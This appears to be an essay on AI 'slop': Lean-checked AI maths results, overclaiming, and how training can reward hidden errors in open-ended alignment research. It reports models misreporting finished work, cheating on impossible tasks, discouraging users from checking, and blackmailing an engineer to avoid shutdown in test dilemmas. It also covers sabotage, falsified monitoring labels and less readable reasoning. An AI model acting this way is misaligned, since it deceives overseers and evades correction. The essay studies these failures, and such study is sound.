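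Lean code may also cover only part of a paper. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture. *ProofVMM* describes an extreme case in which a contribution to another project contained 21 theorems that the kernel had accepted, but none was a step toward the intended result, which remained open.

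In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems, both in Lean and in ordinary prose. They welcome the prospect of formalising much more of mathematics, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

### Results that have held up

In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with an "exotic" sphere, a space that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean accepted the proof of this counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the six accompanying papers claim more, including that infinitely many such spheres exist. Human readers still have to check those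 wider claims.

Mathematicians can also establish a result by proving it in other ways. The Komlós conjecture predicts that vectors of length at most 1 can always be added or subtracted so that no coordinate of the total exceeds a fixed constant, however many vectors there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts how mathematicians built on the first proof, a technical one that researchers found with AI and that gave a constant of about 7.5. Another team lowered the constant to about 6.9 with AI assistance. Several mathematicians simplified the argument, and two found a version that avoids most of the advanced tools. A hidden error in the first proof would no longer matter much, because other proofs now support the theorem.

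OpenAI's earlier release, a set of ten results from August 2026, had complete Lean proofs for all its main theorems. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 human assessments of these results that their own project had collected. They found no confirmed error in a main result. One referee wanted major revisions to a chapter on geometry because the written argument was too compressed to verify. In such a case, readers can rely on the theorem because of its Lean proof, but they cannot learn from the written argument.

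Later work also strengthened some of the ten. One of OpenAI's theorems is about finding the point of a regular grid that is nearest to a given point. It showed that even approximating the answer to within a factor of n^(1/400) is hard, where n is the number of dimensions. Another researcher, Song, then proved the same for factors up to nearly n^(1/8). Song's theorem implies OpenAI's, because a problem that is hard with a looser tolerance is also hard with a tighter one.

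Criticism of AI proofs can also be wrong, so a count of reported errors may be too high. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a reviewer who found what looked like a serious mistake in another of the ten results. The automatic conversion of the PDF to text had dropped a bar above a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was correct for the altered formula but did not apply to the real one. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes a test in which experts confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged. The other three proofs were correct, and the judge had faulted them for omitting a case that the theorem did not include.

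### Novelty, autonomy and significance

A correct proof can still be slop if the claims about it are exaggerated. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice-president, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of these problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. The database lists a problem as open if Bloom does not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature. Finding them was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

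The Google DeepMind study, which covered 700 of the same problems, was more careful about novelty. Of its 13 correct answers, five appeared to be new and eight came from earlier publications. The researchers concluded that most of these problems had remained open because few people had paid attention to them.

Companies now seem less likely to announce old theorems as new. When an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures in geometry in May 2026, the company published the proof with a paper by mathematicians who had checked it. Bloom was among them, according to *AI Math Proof Verification*.

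Borrowed arguments remain a problem. In June 2026, several First Proof solutions to a problem about Möbius bands followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line and with the same letters labelling the figure. Two did not cite it. Schwartz had written the problem, which may explain why the referees recognised the source so quickly. *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026) reports that two mathematicians also recognised their own uncited arguments in OpenAI's August results. Lean had checked those proofs, but it cannot check whether an idea is new.

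Citations are improving, though from a low level. The June referees reported missing or incorrect references in at least eight of the ten solutions by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. In October, First Proof judged the references adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Astra solved seven problems, so at least three of its correct proofs did not adequately cite earlier work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

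Claims of autonomy are harder for outsiders to assess. During the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, OpenAI's researchers sometimes asked the model to refine or clarify its work, and passed its proofs to ChatGPT for checking and formatting. OpenAI disclosed this help, but the organisers could not verify how much people had contributed to any entry. From the second round onwards, First Proof ran the systems itself, with no human input after the start. OpenAI's October release offers less evidence, because it included the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The company says results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average. That average is a poor guide to the most impressive result, the theorem about the zeta function, because OpenAI did not obtain it by the standard procedure.

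The significance of the release depends partly on how people count its results. The 722 manuscripts concern 372 problems. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of these, or about 234, and only special cases for another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of the problems it tried, which is remarkable for a single research project but a much smaller number than the one in the headlines. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) proposes testing models on a random sample of conjectures from recent papers, to avoid the bias of judging them by famous successes.

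Wrong proofs have declined much more clearly than overclaiming. Models that could barely earn marks on school olympiad problems in early 2025 were proving major theorems 18 months later, and Lean can now remove the remaining logical errors from much of this work. Greater capability helps less with overclaiming, which comes partly from people who have reasons to make a result sound new or important. Models can help by searching the literature more thoroughly, and the improvement in citations suggests they have begun to do so.

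Correct proofs can create a further problem if nobody understands them. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says it believes AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding the contents. The committee therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes all submissions with the authors' names, and requires a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice the number for earlier editions.

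The limit and the publicity discourage people from submitting papers they have barely read. The video is a more direct test, because an author who can explain the hardest step, where AI proofs have tended to be vague, has probably thought about whether it works. But a fluent speaker could still explain a false lemma convincingly, and an author with a correct proof in Lean might be unable to explain why it works.

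## The argument that better models will stop producing slop

Errors have fallen fastest where people can check the answer. Optimists expect the rest of research to follow, and their argument has three premises:

1. Slop comes from missing skill, including the skill of noticing one's own mistakes.
2. Skill that a model learns on tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them.
3. Developers have commercial reasons to supply that skill.

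If all three hold, slop should become less common even in research that nobody can check directly. If skill at checkable work doesn't carry over to such research, slop should become less common in mathematics and programming but persist in much of alignment research.

### The skill of noticing mistakes

Seth Herd argues that the skill models lack is metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* gives examples such as recalling what is still uncertain before changing the subject, and estimating how much a conclusion matters before accepting it. Much of the skill is remembering to do these things at the right moment. People practise them until they become automatic, so they seldom write them down. Almost any text can teach a model grammar, and many can teach it some reasoning, but few record how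 the writer managed that reasoning. Herd therefore expects metacognition to be harder for models to learn than grammar or reasoning.

Herd's main evidence is a comparison of people and models. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) recorded people thinking aloud as they solved 30 problems, and had 15 models write out their reasoning on the same problems. Ten of the problems were well-structured story problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy (one concerned a friend who is attentive in person but takes a day or two to answer messages), and ten were case analyses with no fixed method. GPT-4.1 then marked where each transcript showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or judging whether the whole approach was working.

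The models used every element that people used, and used 25 of the 28 more often. But while people checked their work about as much on the case analyses as on the story problems, the models checked theirs much less on the case analyses. As the problems became less structured, people commented more on the limits of their own knowledge, and the models did so less. Li and colleagues suggest that the models learned to check their work from training on problems with verifiable answers, and so do it mainly where they can recompute an answer.

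Failed attempts by people and models also looked different. On a scale from 0 to 2, the logical coherence of people's reasoning averaged 1.81 when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong. For the models, the difference was only 0.18. People who were lost tended to show it, and some said they were bad at this type of problem. The models' wrong reasoning read almost as smoothly as their correct reasoning, although the share of it spent checking individual steps was 71% smaller.

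Some of the missing skill seems easy to supply. Li and colleagues gave models an outline of the steps that successful attempts tended to follow. For a dilemma, the steps were to identify the values in conflict, list possible resolutions and work out where each would lead. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points in accuracy on ill-structured problems and 18.8 points on dilemmas, while weaker models lost accuracy. Herd worked from an earlier version of the study, in which such guidance hurt almost as often as it helped. The revised results support the argument better.

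But "accuracy" is a doubtful measure here. For problems without a verifiable answer, GPT-4.1 graded each response by comparing it with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the gain may reflect only a closer match to another language model's standard of quality. The models compared were also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

Herd also points to research in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, could predict whether its answer was correct, though the signal carried over only partly from one topic to another. In another experiment, a modest amount of training in writing critiques greatly improved performance on difficult mathematics. A model may therefore contain information about its own errors that it doesn't use.

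That would explain why models often name a flaw at once when asked, as Greenblatt and others have observed. But this observation is also a problem for the argument, because a model that can recognise the flaw when asked already has that skill. Herd can answer that remembering to look is part of the skill. The other explanation is that training has taught the model to make its work look successful, in which case greater skill may only make it better at that.

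Impossible tasks help separate the two explanations, because no amount of skill can complete them and the only good response is to say that they can't be done. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Weak programming can't explain those results, and a failure to notice that something was wrong can't easily explain the cheating. Missing skill probably explains much of the slop, but not all of it.

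### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Developers can train models on mathematics and code on an enormous scale because a program can check the answers. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the resulting skill spreads to other work.

Amodei argued from the precedent of OpenAI's early GPT models. The first learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at that kind of text did little for other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Amodei remembered that when he gave a model a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression. He thinks the same change is happening in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards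 for good results, as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

Amodei said that substantial skill already carries over from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". His one fundamental doubt, a small one, was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objected that the emphasis on verification suggested a lack of faith in general skill, since people become good at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that if he was wrong, models would still master everything verifiable and much of the rest, but not all of it.

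His examples are easier to judge than much of alignment research. Checking whether a spacecraft reaches Mars or a gene-editing tool cuts DNA in the right place is slow and expensive, but the result is clear. Readers can tell whether they enjoyed a novel.

Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about writing, which people sometimes offer as proof that models can do fuzzy tasks. Good prose is easy to recognise, so people's ratings make a reliable training signal. On this account, models write well because developers trained them on similar writing, with feedback from people or from the models' own critiques, so skill at algebra did not have to carry over to prose. The same method would fail on hard-to-supervise tasks, where ratings are unreliable.

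Amodei gave no measurements, and Bowkis and colleagues offer a rival explanation without an experiment that rules out his. They do explain why such an experiment is difficult. Suppose a developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. Nobody can reliably grade the designs, so the developer trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which anyone can grade. The model may learn what makes other models honest or only the quirks of the tests, and finding out which would require someone to grade its designs.

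One partial solution is to test models on research questions that scientists answered only after the models' training data ended. Another is to have novices supervise models on tasks that experts can judge, then ask the experts how well the models did. Both would measure whether skill carries over to work the supervisors can't check, though only on questions that somebody can answer.

The comparison with human reasoning is a small piece of direct evidence that the habit of checking does not transfer easily, since the models checked their case analyses less carefully than their story problems. Later models may do better, but no comparable study has tested them.

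Researchers have studied transfer more closely in alignment training, which aims to improve a model's conduct rather than its research. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas raised the test score but didn't improve results on separate audits. The researchers got better results by training the model to advise people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The model's own misbehaviour in the dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

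In one test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic's summary, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test.

Seven months later, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training generalized and others did not. But they could score each method by whether the model threatened an engineer, which is easy to see. A developer trying to remove subtle errors from alignment arguments would have no such score for choosing among methods.

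The overall record suggests that gains on verifiable tasks transfer only partly to open-ended ones. In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. A gap can grow while both kinds of work improve. If the error rate fell from 40% to 5% on verifiable tasks and from 60% to 40% on open-ended ones, the gap would widen from 20 points to 35. METR has found progress on tasks that are hard to score. Partial transfer is close to the partial failure that Amodei described, and under it slop would decline everywhere but much more slowly in open-ended research.

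### What customers pay for

Reliability is very valuable to AI companies, because customers can give more work to an agent whose output they don't have to check, and a model that stops reasoning at the right point uses less computing power. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing at the beginning of 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Herd expects some of the benefit to reach research, because habits such as checking an important answer from several angles are useful for almost any question.

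But customers pay for reliability that they can notice. Suppose a developer loses $1,000 of business whenever a customer notices a fault. If customers notice 95% of crashes and 2% of plausible but unsound recommendations, preventing a crash is worth $950 to the developer and preventing an unsound recommendation is worth $20. With limited staff, the developer will fix the crashes first, even though an unsound recommendation may do the customer far more harm.

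Customers may like some errors, especially flattering ones. A reader told Herd that better metacognition alone might reduce slop a lot in coding but only marginally in conversation. Herd agreed that the cause of sycophancy would remain and said it "will cause slop no matter how capable the LLM is". Herd expects the most valuable systems to be those that replace human work, where correct answers matter more than pleasing the user. But training will probably serve both purposes, so Herd thinks the incentive for sycophantic slop will remain.

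The objection can be taken too far. Developers look for some faults that customers might never notice, and they published the figures for their own models' cheating and lying on impossible tasks. Customers may also discover an error later, for instance when a drug that a model recommended fails in a trial. If customers can trace the failure to the model, developers have a reason to prevent such errors. In much research nobody can trace the failure, because a misleading theory may waste a little time at many laboratories without any of them losing enough to complain.

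Academic research on models is similarly biased towards what is easy to measure. Li and colleagues examined 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 46% dealt with sequential organisation, such as reasoning step by step. Few dealt with self-awareness, which includes judging whether the model can solve the problem.

AI companies that rely on their own models for alignment research have a much stronger reason to want that work to be right than to want it to be pleasing. But they can reward only the quality that their researchers can recognise.

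### What breakthroughs prove

A commenter on Wentworth's January 2025 argument about slop pointed out that developers would also test their models on problems that are easy to verify. Once AI was solving long-standing puzzles in physics or biology and making surprising predictions that experiments could test, people would know that it could produce more than slop. AI has since made breakthroughs in mathematics, many with computer-checked proofs.

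These results show that language models can do more than imitate the appearance of research. They also suggest that success on checkable tasks requires some judgement. A program can check whether a finished proof is valid, but whoever writes the proof must choose a promising approach long before there is anything to check, and models have evidently become good at choosing one in mathematics.

They say much less about alignment, because Wentworth expected them too. He replied to the commenter that the same AI would make real breakthroughs in other fields and produce slop in alignment. Where answers are hard to verify, he argued, training would reward those that play to the evaluators' biases. Wentworth added that models were already at their most impressive in mathematics and programming contests, the easiest cases to verify. (His own best guess was that strong AI would first need another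 advance as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.)

An observation is weak evidence for either side when both predicted it. Suppose major mathematical breakthroughs by the end of 2026 had a 90% chance under the optimists' theory and an 80% chance under Wentworth's. The breakthroughs then multiply the odds in the optimists' favour by 90/80, or 1.125, so someone who began at even odds should now give their theory a probability of about 53%. Sound answers to open-ended questions would be better evidence. If those had a 90% chance under the optimists' theory and a 30% chance under Wentworth's, the same person would move from even odds to 75%.

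A breakthrough also shows a model's best work, after somebody has discarded the failures. Suppose a model is equally skilled in mathematics and alignment, and one in ten of its answers in each field is right. With a perfect proof checker, its developer accepts only sound mathematical results. But if the developer cannot tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, nine in ten of the proposals it accepts are wrong.

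### Whether a sloppy AI could improve itself

In Wentworth's story, an AI that produces only slop about alignment still helps to build superintelligence. Steven Byrnes, a commenter who equated a sloppy AI with one that doesn't work very well, asked Demski why the AI's ideas for improving itself wouldn't also sound good but fail. If they did, slop would delay superintelligence as well as a solution to alignment.

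Demski replied that developers can quickly test the immediate effects of a proposed improvement. They make the change, measure the model's performance, and keep the change if the score rises. An AI could propose many useless changes without doing much harm, because the tests would eliminate them. Developers could also train the AI on the results to make it less sloppy about short-term effects. The dangerous changes are those that seem to work but cause trouble later.

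Demski compared such an AI's abilities to a landscape with cliffs. The AI performs very well on a wide range of tasks but fails abruptly just beyond that range. People who have seen only the good performance may assume that it continues, and the AI may make the same assumption.

This reply explains how a model could be strong enough to speed up AI development but too weak for safety work. Byrnes largely accepted that this could happen. He thinks building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, partly because the latter allows trial and error. But he objected that "slop" adds nothing to this explanation, since an AI that answers "I don't know" also fails to solve alignment, and people will build superintelligence anyway.

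Demski thinks it does matter, because an honest "I don't know" might persuade a developer to wait. He conceded that this depends on the leading companies caring about their own AI's assessment of whether it is safe to proceed. Byrnes's objection gives little support to the hope that slop will disappear in time, because an AI can be dangerously capable in one field and still produce slop in another where it is weak.

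### Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has made a more detailed case that alignment research in particular can succeed. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he based his optimism partly on the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it, including in alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he relied more on measured progress and wrote that he had never been so optimistic.

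Leike had been nervous in early 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to exploit flaws in software tests and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. His main evidence of improvement came from automated audits, in which one model tries to draw another into misbehaviour and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in September 2025 than the Claude 4 models had in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike concluded that fairly simple training could correct the problems as they arose.

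He also admitted that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. The team did not know why, but its best guess was that reasoning does not help with the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers, so methods that work by improving reasoning do not help either.

Leike thinks developers may be able to work around this. They only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, so they do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could still read and understand the work of a model at that level. They could write scoring rules for more kinds of research and refine the rules until they were hard to exploit. Where models lack the judgement to pick good ideas, developers could try many ideas, keep the best results and replicate those repeatedly.

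Later evidence supports part of this plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed methods that corrected faults more effectively than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. The agents' corrections also worked on a test they had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting from the human researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results. But the study covered only faults that existing tests could measure. Anthropic cautions that those tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that nobody checked whether the corrections would survive extensive further training.

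Replication would expose results that arose by chance, but not badly designed experiments. Leike also points out that decisions based on research judgement take up only a small fraction of his team's time. Those decisions may still determine whether the rest of the work is useful, just as the usefulness of an experiment depends on what it measures.

A commenter on his post added that people can't check such judgement as a separate stage, because an agent that writes the code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns deserve attention. Leike answered that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much, but he called performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points.

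The plan also depends on people being able to follow what the models do, which is becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers can still read the finished work, but they see less of how the model arrived at it.

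Events since January have also weakened the evidence from audits. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for monitoring AI. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These examples show that near-perfect results on one test of conduct did not extend to all similar conduct, though none of them is slop.

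Good behaviour in current models has not reassured everyone at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Leike himself describes current alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still understand what models produce. Once they no longer can, he writes, researchers would be trying to raise a score on a test they could neither inspect nor fully trust.

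## How training can make errors harder to see

Research plans and arguments have no answer key, so developers often train models on approval. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge some of a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then uses the reward model to score many new outputs from the first model, and adjusts the first model to produce more outputs like those that scored well. Some developers also use a language model as a judge.

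Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time would accept it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, but it improves correctness only to the extent that the score depends on correctness. Errors that graders notice become rarer because they reduce the model's reward, but training does nothing to discourage the errors that graders miss.

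That alone would leave a model with fewer obvious errors and as many subtle ones as before. The greater danger is that hiding a failure may be easier than avoiding it. Fernandez, a commenter on Ryan Greenblatt's post about misaligned AI, argues that training can favour real success over apparent success only if the grader can tell them apart. When the grader can't, training tends to favour apparent success because it takes less work.

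Suppose a research task has one difficult part. If the model attempts it, it succeeds 60% of the time, and the grader accepts only the successful attempts. If the model leaves the part out without disclosing this, the grader misses the omission and accepts the work 75% of the time. If the model discloses the omission, the grader always rejects the work. Training therefore pushes the model towards leaving the part out without disclosing it, and this can happen even if the model has no plan to deceive.

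In this example, the model scores higher on average by silently skipping the part whenever its chance of success is below 75%, the share of omissions the grader misses. A better model that succeeded 80% of the time would score higher by doing the work, so greater skill can fix the problem on a given task. But the problem can return on a harder task, where success is less likely and omissions may be harder to notice. Part-marks for admitting an omission would have to exceed 75% of full marks to make admission score higher than silence, and the model would then do best by skipping the part every time and saying so. If the grader noticed more than 40% of omissions, an honest attempt would be the best choice.

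### Removed or disguised

Take again the model that makes 20 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones per 100 outputs. The checks catch 95% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, so they miss 4.5 errors. Suppose the developer also uses these checks in training, and training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often the checks catch it. Training then removes 19 obvious errors and 1.5 subtle ones, leaving 1 obvious error and 3.5 subtle ones. Of these, the checks miss 0.05 obvious errors and 2.45 subtle ones, or 2.5 in total.

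Now suppose that a share s of the 19 removed errors returns in subtle form. Each of these has a 70% chance of going undetected, so the total becomes

undetected errors = 2.5 + 0.7 × 19s = 2.5 + 13.3s.

This reaches the original 4.5 when s is about 15%, so fewer than three disguised errors cancel the benefit of removing all the others.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Undetected errors | Residual error |
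|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.7% |
| All 19 removed | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| 15% of the 19 disguised | 1 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.6% |
| 30% of the 19 disguised | 1 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 6.7% |

At 15%, the model makes about 7 errors per 100 outputs instead of 25. Residual error is also slightly lower than before, because more of the accepted work is correct. Residual error returns to its old level when s is about 22%, and above that, accepted work is less trustworthy than it was before training.

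More training with the same checks would keep removing subtle errors as long as the checks caught 30% of them. But no amount of this training would remove the disguised errors if they took a form the checks never caught.

Optimists in effect expect s to be close to zero, because a model that learns to do the work properly leaves no errors to be hidden. Pessimists expect it to be larger, especially on work that is hard to check. Measuring s requires evaluating the model's work from before and after training with a better check than the one used in training.

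### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues did something close to this in 2024, using two kinds of task with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The models were small even by 2024 standards, with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

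The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built for that task and another with a reward model built from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own. Human evaluators then judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

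| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 70% | 52% |

Training barely changed how often the programs were correct, but it made many errors harder to see. The catch rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems cannot explain the drop. If 65 of every 100 programs were wrong at both stages, the evaluators would have accepted about 19 of the wrong ones before training and 31 afterwards.

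Before training, the model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and it invented more persuasive evidence, such as statistics that did not appear in the passage. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier program was easy to reject but had passed 58.3% of that set.

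The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but doubt that the experiment shows how often this happens in practice. They found that the training code kept only a small opening portion of each passage. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model did not receive any of the passage and therefore could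 not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model in training usually couldn't either, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then used the newer Llama 3.1 to repeat the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole passage and asked for reasoning before the answer, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the choice of model or the wording of the prompts.

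In a reply printed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Wen and colleagues defended their decision to limit the reward model's information. They wanted to imitate real evaluators, who often don't have time to check a long source. They agreed that the leading laboratories could afford to train on whole passages, but said many other companies might not be able to.

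The two experiments are more compatible than the argument over them suggests. Training taught the model to find the truth when the reward depended on it, but produced no such gain when the reward could not. In the latter case, training also made the original model's wrong answers more persuasive. The question-answering results are therefore informative about work that graders cannot check, which is the kind that worries pessimists, but they are a poor guide to training in general.

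The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not repeat the programming experiment or the part with human evaluators, so they could not test whether people would find a newer model's wrong answers more convincing after training.

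### Greenblatt's experience with Claude

The evidence about much stronger models is less controlled. In an April 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on research and large programming projects. Models seemed to Greenblatt to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially where the work was hard to check. A project would seem to be going well, and it would become clear only later how little the model had achieved.

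In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that it could handle several operations at once and be interrupted. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the unchanged code. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. It didn't mention that the program still used them, though it admitted this when Greenblatt asked.

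Another time, a model ran a script to set up some computers, received error messages showing that it had failed, and reported that the job was done. On a different project, Greenblatt asked a model to describe the differences between several competing attempts to raise a score and combine them. One attempt relied on blatant cheating, but the model did not clearly point this out, and Greenblatt wasted time improving the combined version.

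Greenblatt also tried to stop Opus 4.5 from finishing early. The model could end its work only by writing a set statement that it had completed a checklist, and it sometimes wrote this without completing the checklist. It also cited time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

Models typically skipped parts that were difficult and hard for a program to check. In the example of the omitted part, training would reward a model for staying silent about such parts. Greenblatt tentatively suspects a similar cause, that training had rewarded models for skipping work they might visibly fail at and for not mentioning it. A commenter who runs a security company described a related habit. When asked to look for security flaws in sound code, models tend to report trivial ones instead of saying that they found nothing. The company puts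 much of its effort into making the model think that someone will check every aspect of its work.

Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often than Opus 4.5, but cheated more. On some kinds of task, Greenblatt saw it cheat well over half the time. Some of the increase may be due to harder tasks, which Greenblatt had begun to give the models at about the time Opus 4.6 came out. Cheating was most common on very hard tasks without a clean automatic score.

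These observations come from one expert's experience with unusually hard tasks, often using agents that ran for a long time without supervision. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see these problems much less, and had heard that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, oversold its work less. Asking another model to review the work helped, although misleading write-ups partly fooled the reviewers too.

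In a comment on Redwood Research's post, an employee of an AI company accepted that the faults were real and more common than the employee had thought, but argued that the post was too pessimistic. The models seemed to follow crude habits learned in training, and they generally admitted mistakes when asked, whereas models this capable might have been pursuing hidden goals or strategically covering up their mistakes. Such habits are easier to detect and measure than deliberate deception. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but had never thought scheming likely at this level of capability, and so found its absence only mildly reassuring. The employee later conceded in a note added to the comment that they had probably underestimated the importance of the faults before reading a draft of the post.

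Another commenter pointed to a possible exception that Anthropic had reported. A version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, had never started one of its subtasks. When the user asked why the subtask was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it further. A model that discourages its user from checking lowers the catch rate even if its errors are no subtler. Anthropic's examples came from various versions of the model, and the company employee doubted that the released version still hid its mistakes in this way.

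### Impossible tasks

Impossible tasks give a more systematic measure, because a tester can count false successes without judging the quality of the work. Developers publish some of these results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

*Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's results for two Claude models, including tests in which the model had to operate a computer through its ordinary screen interface.

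| Model and type of impossible task | Cheating rate | Rate when told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, programming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

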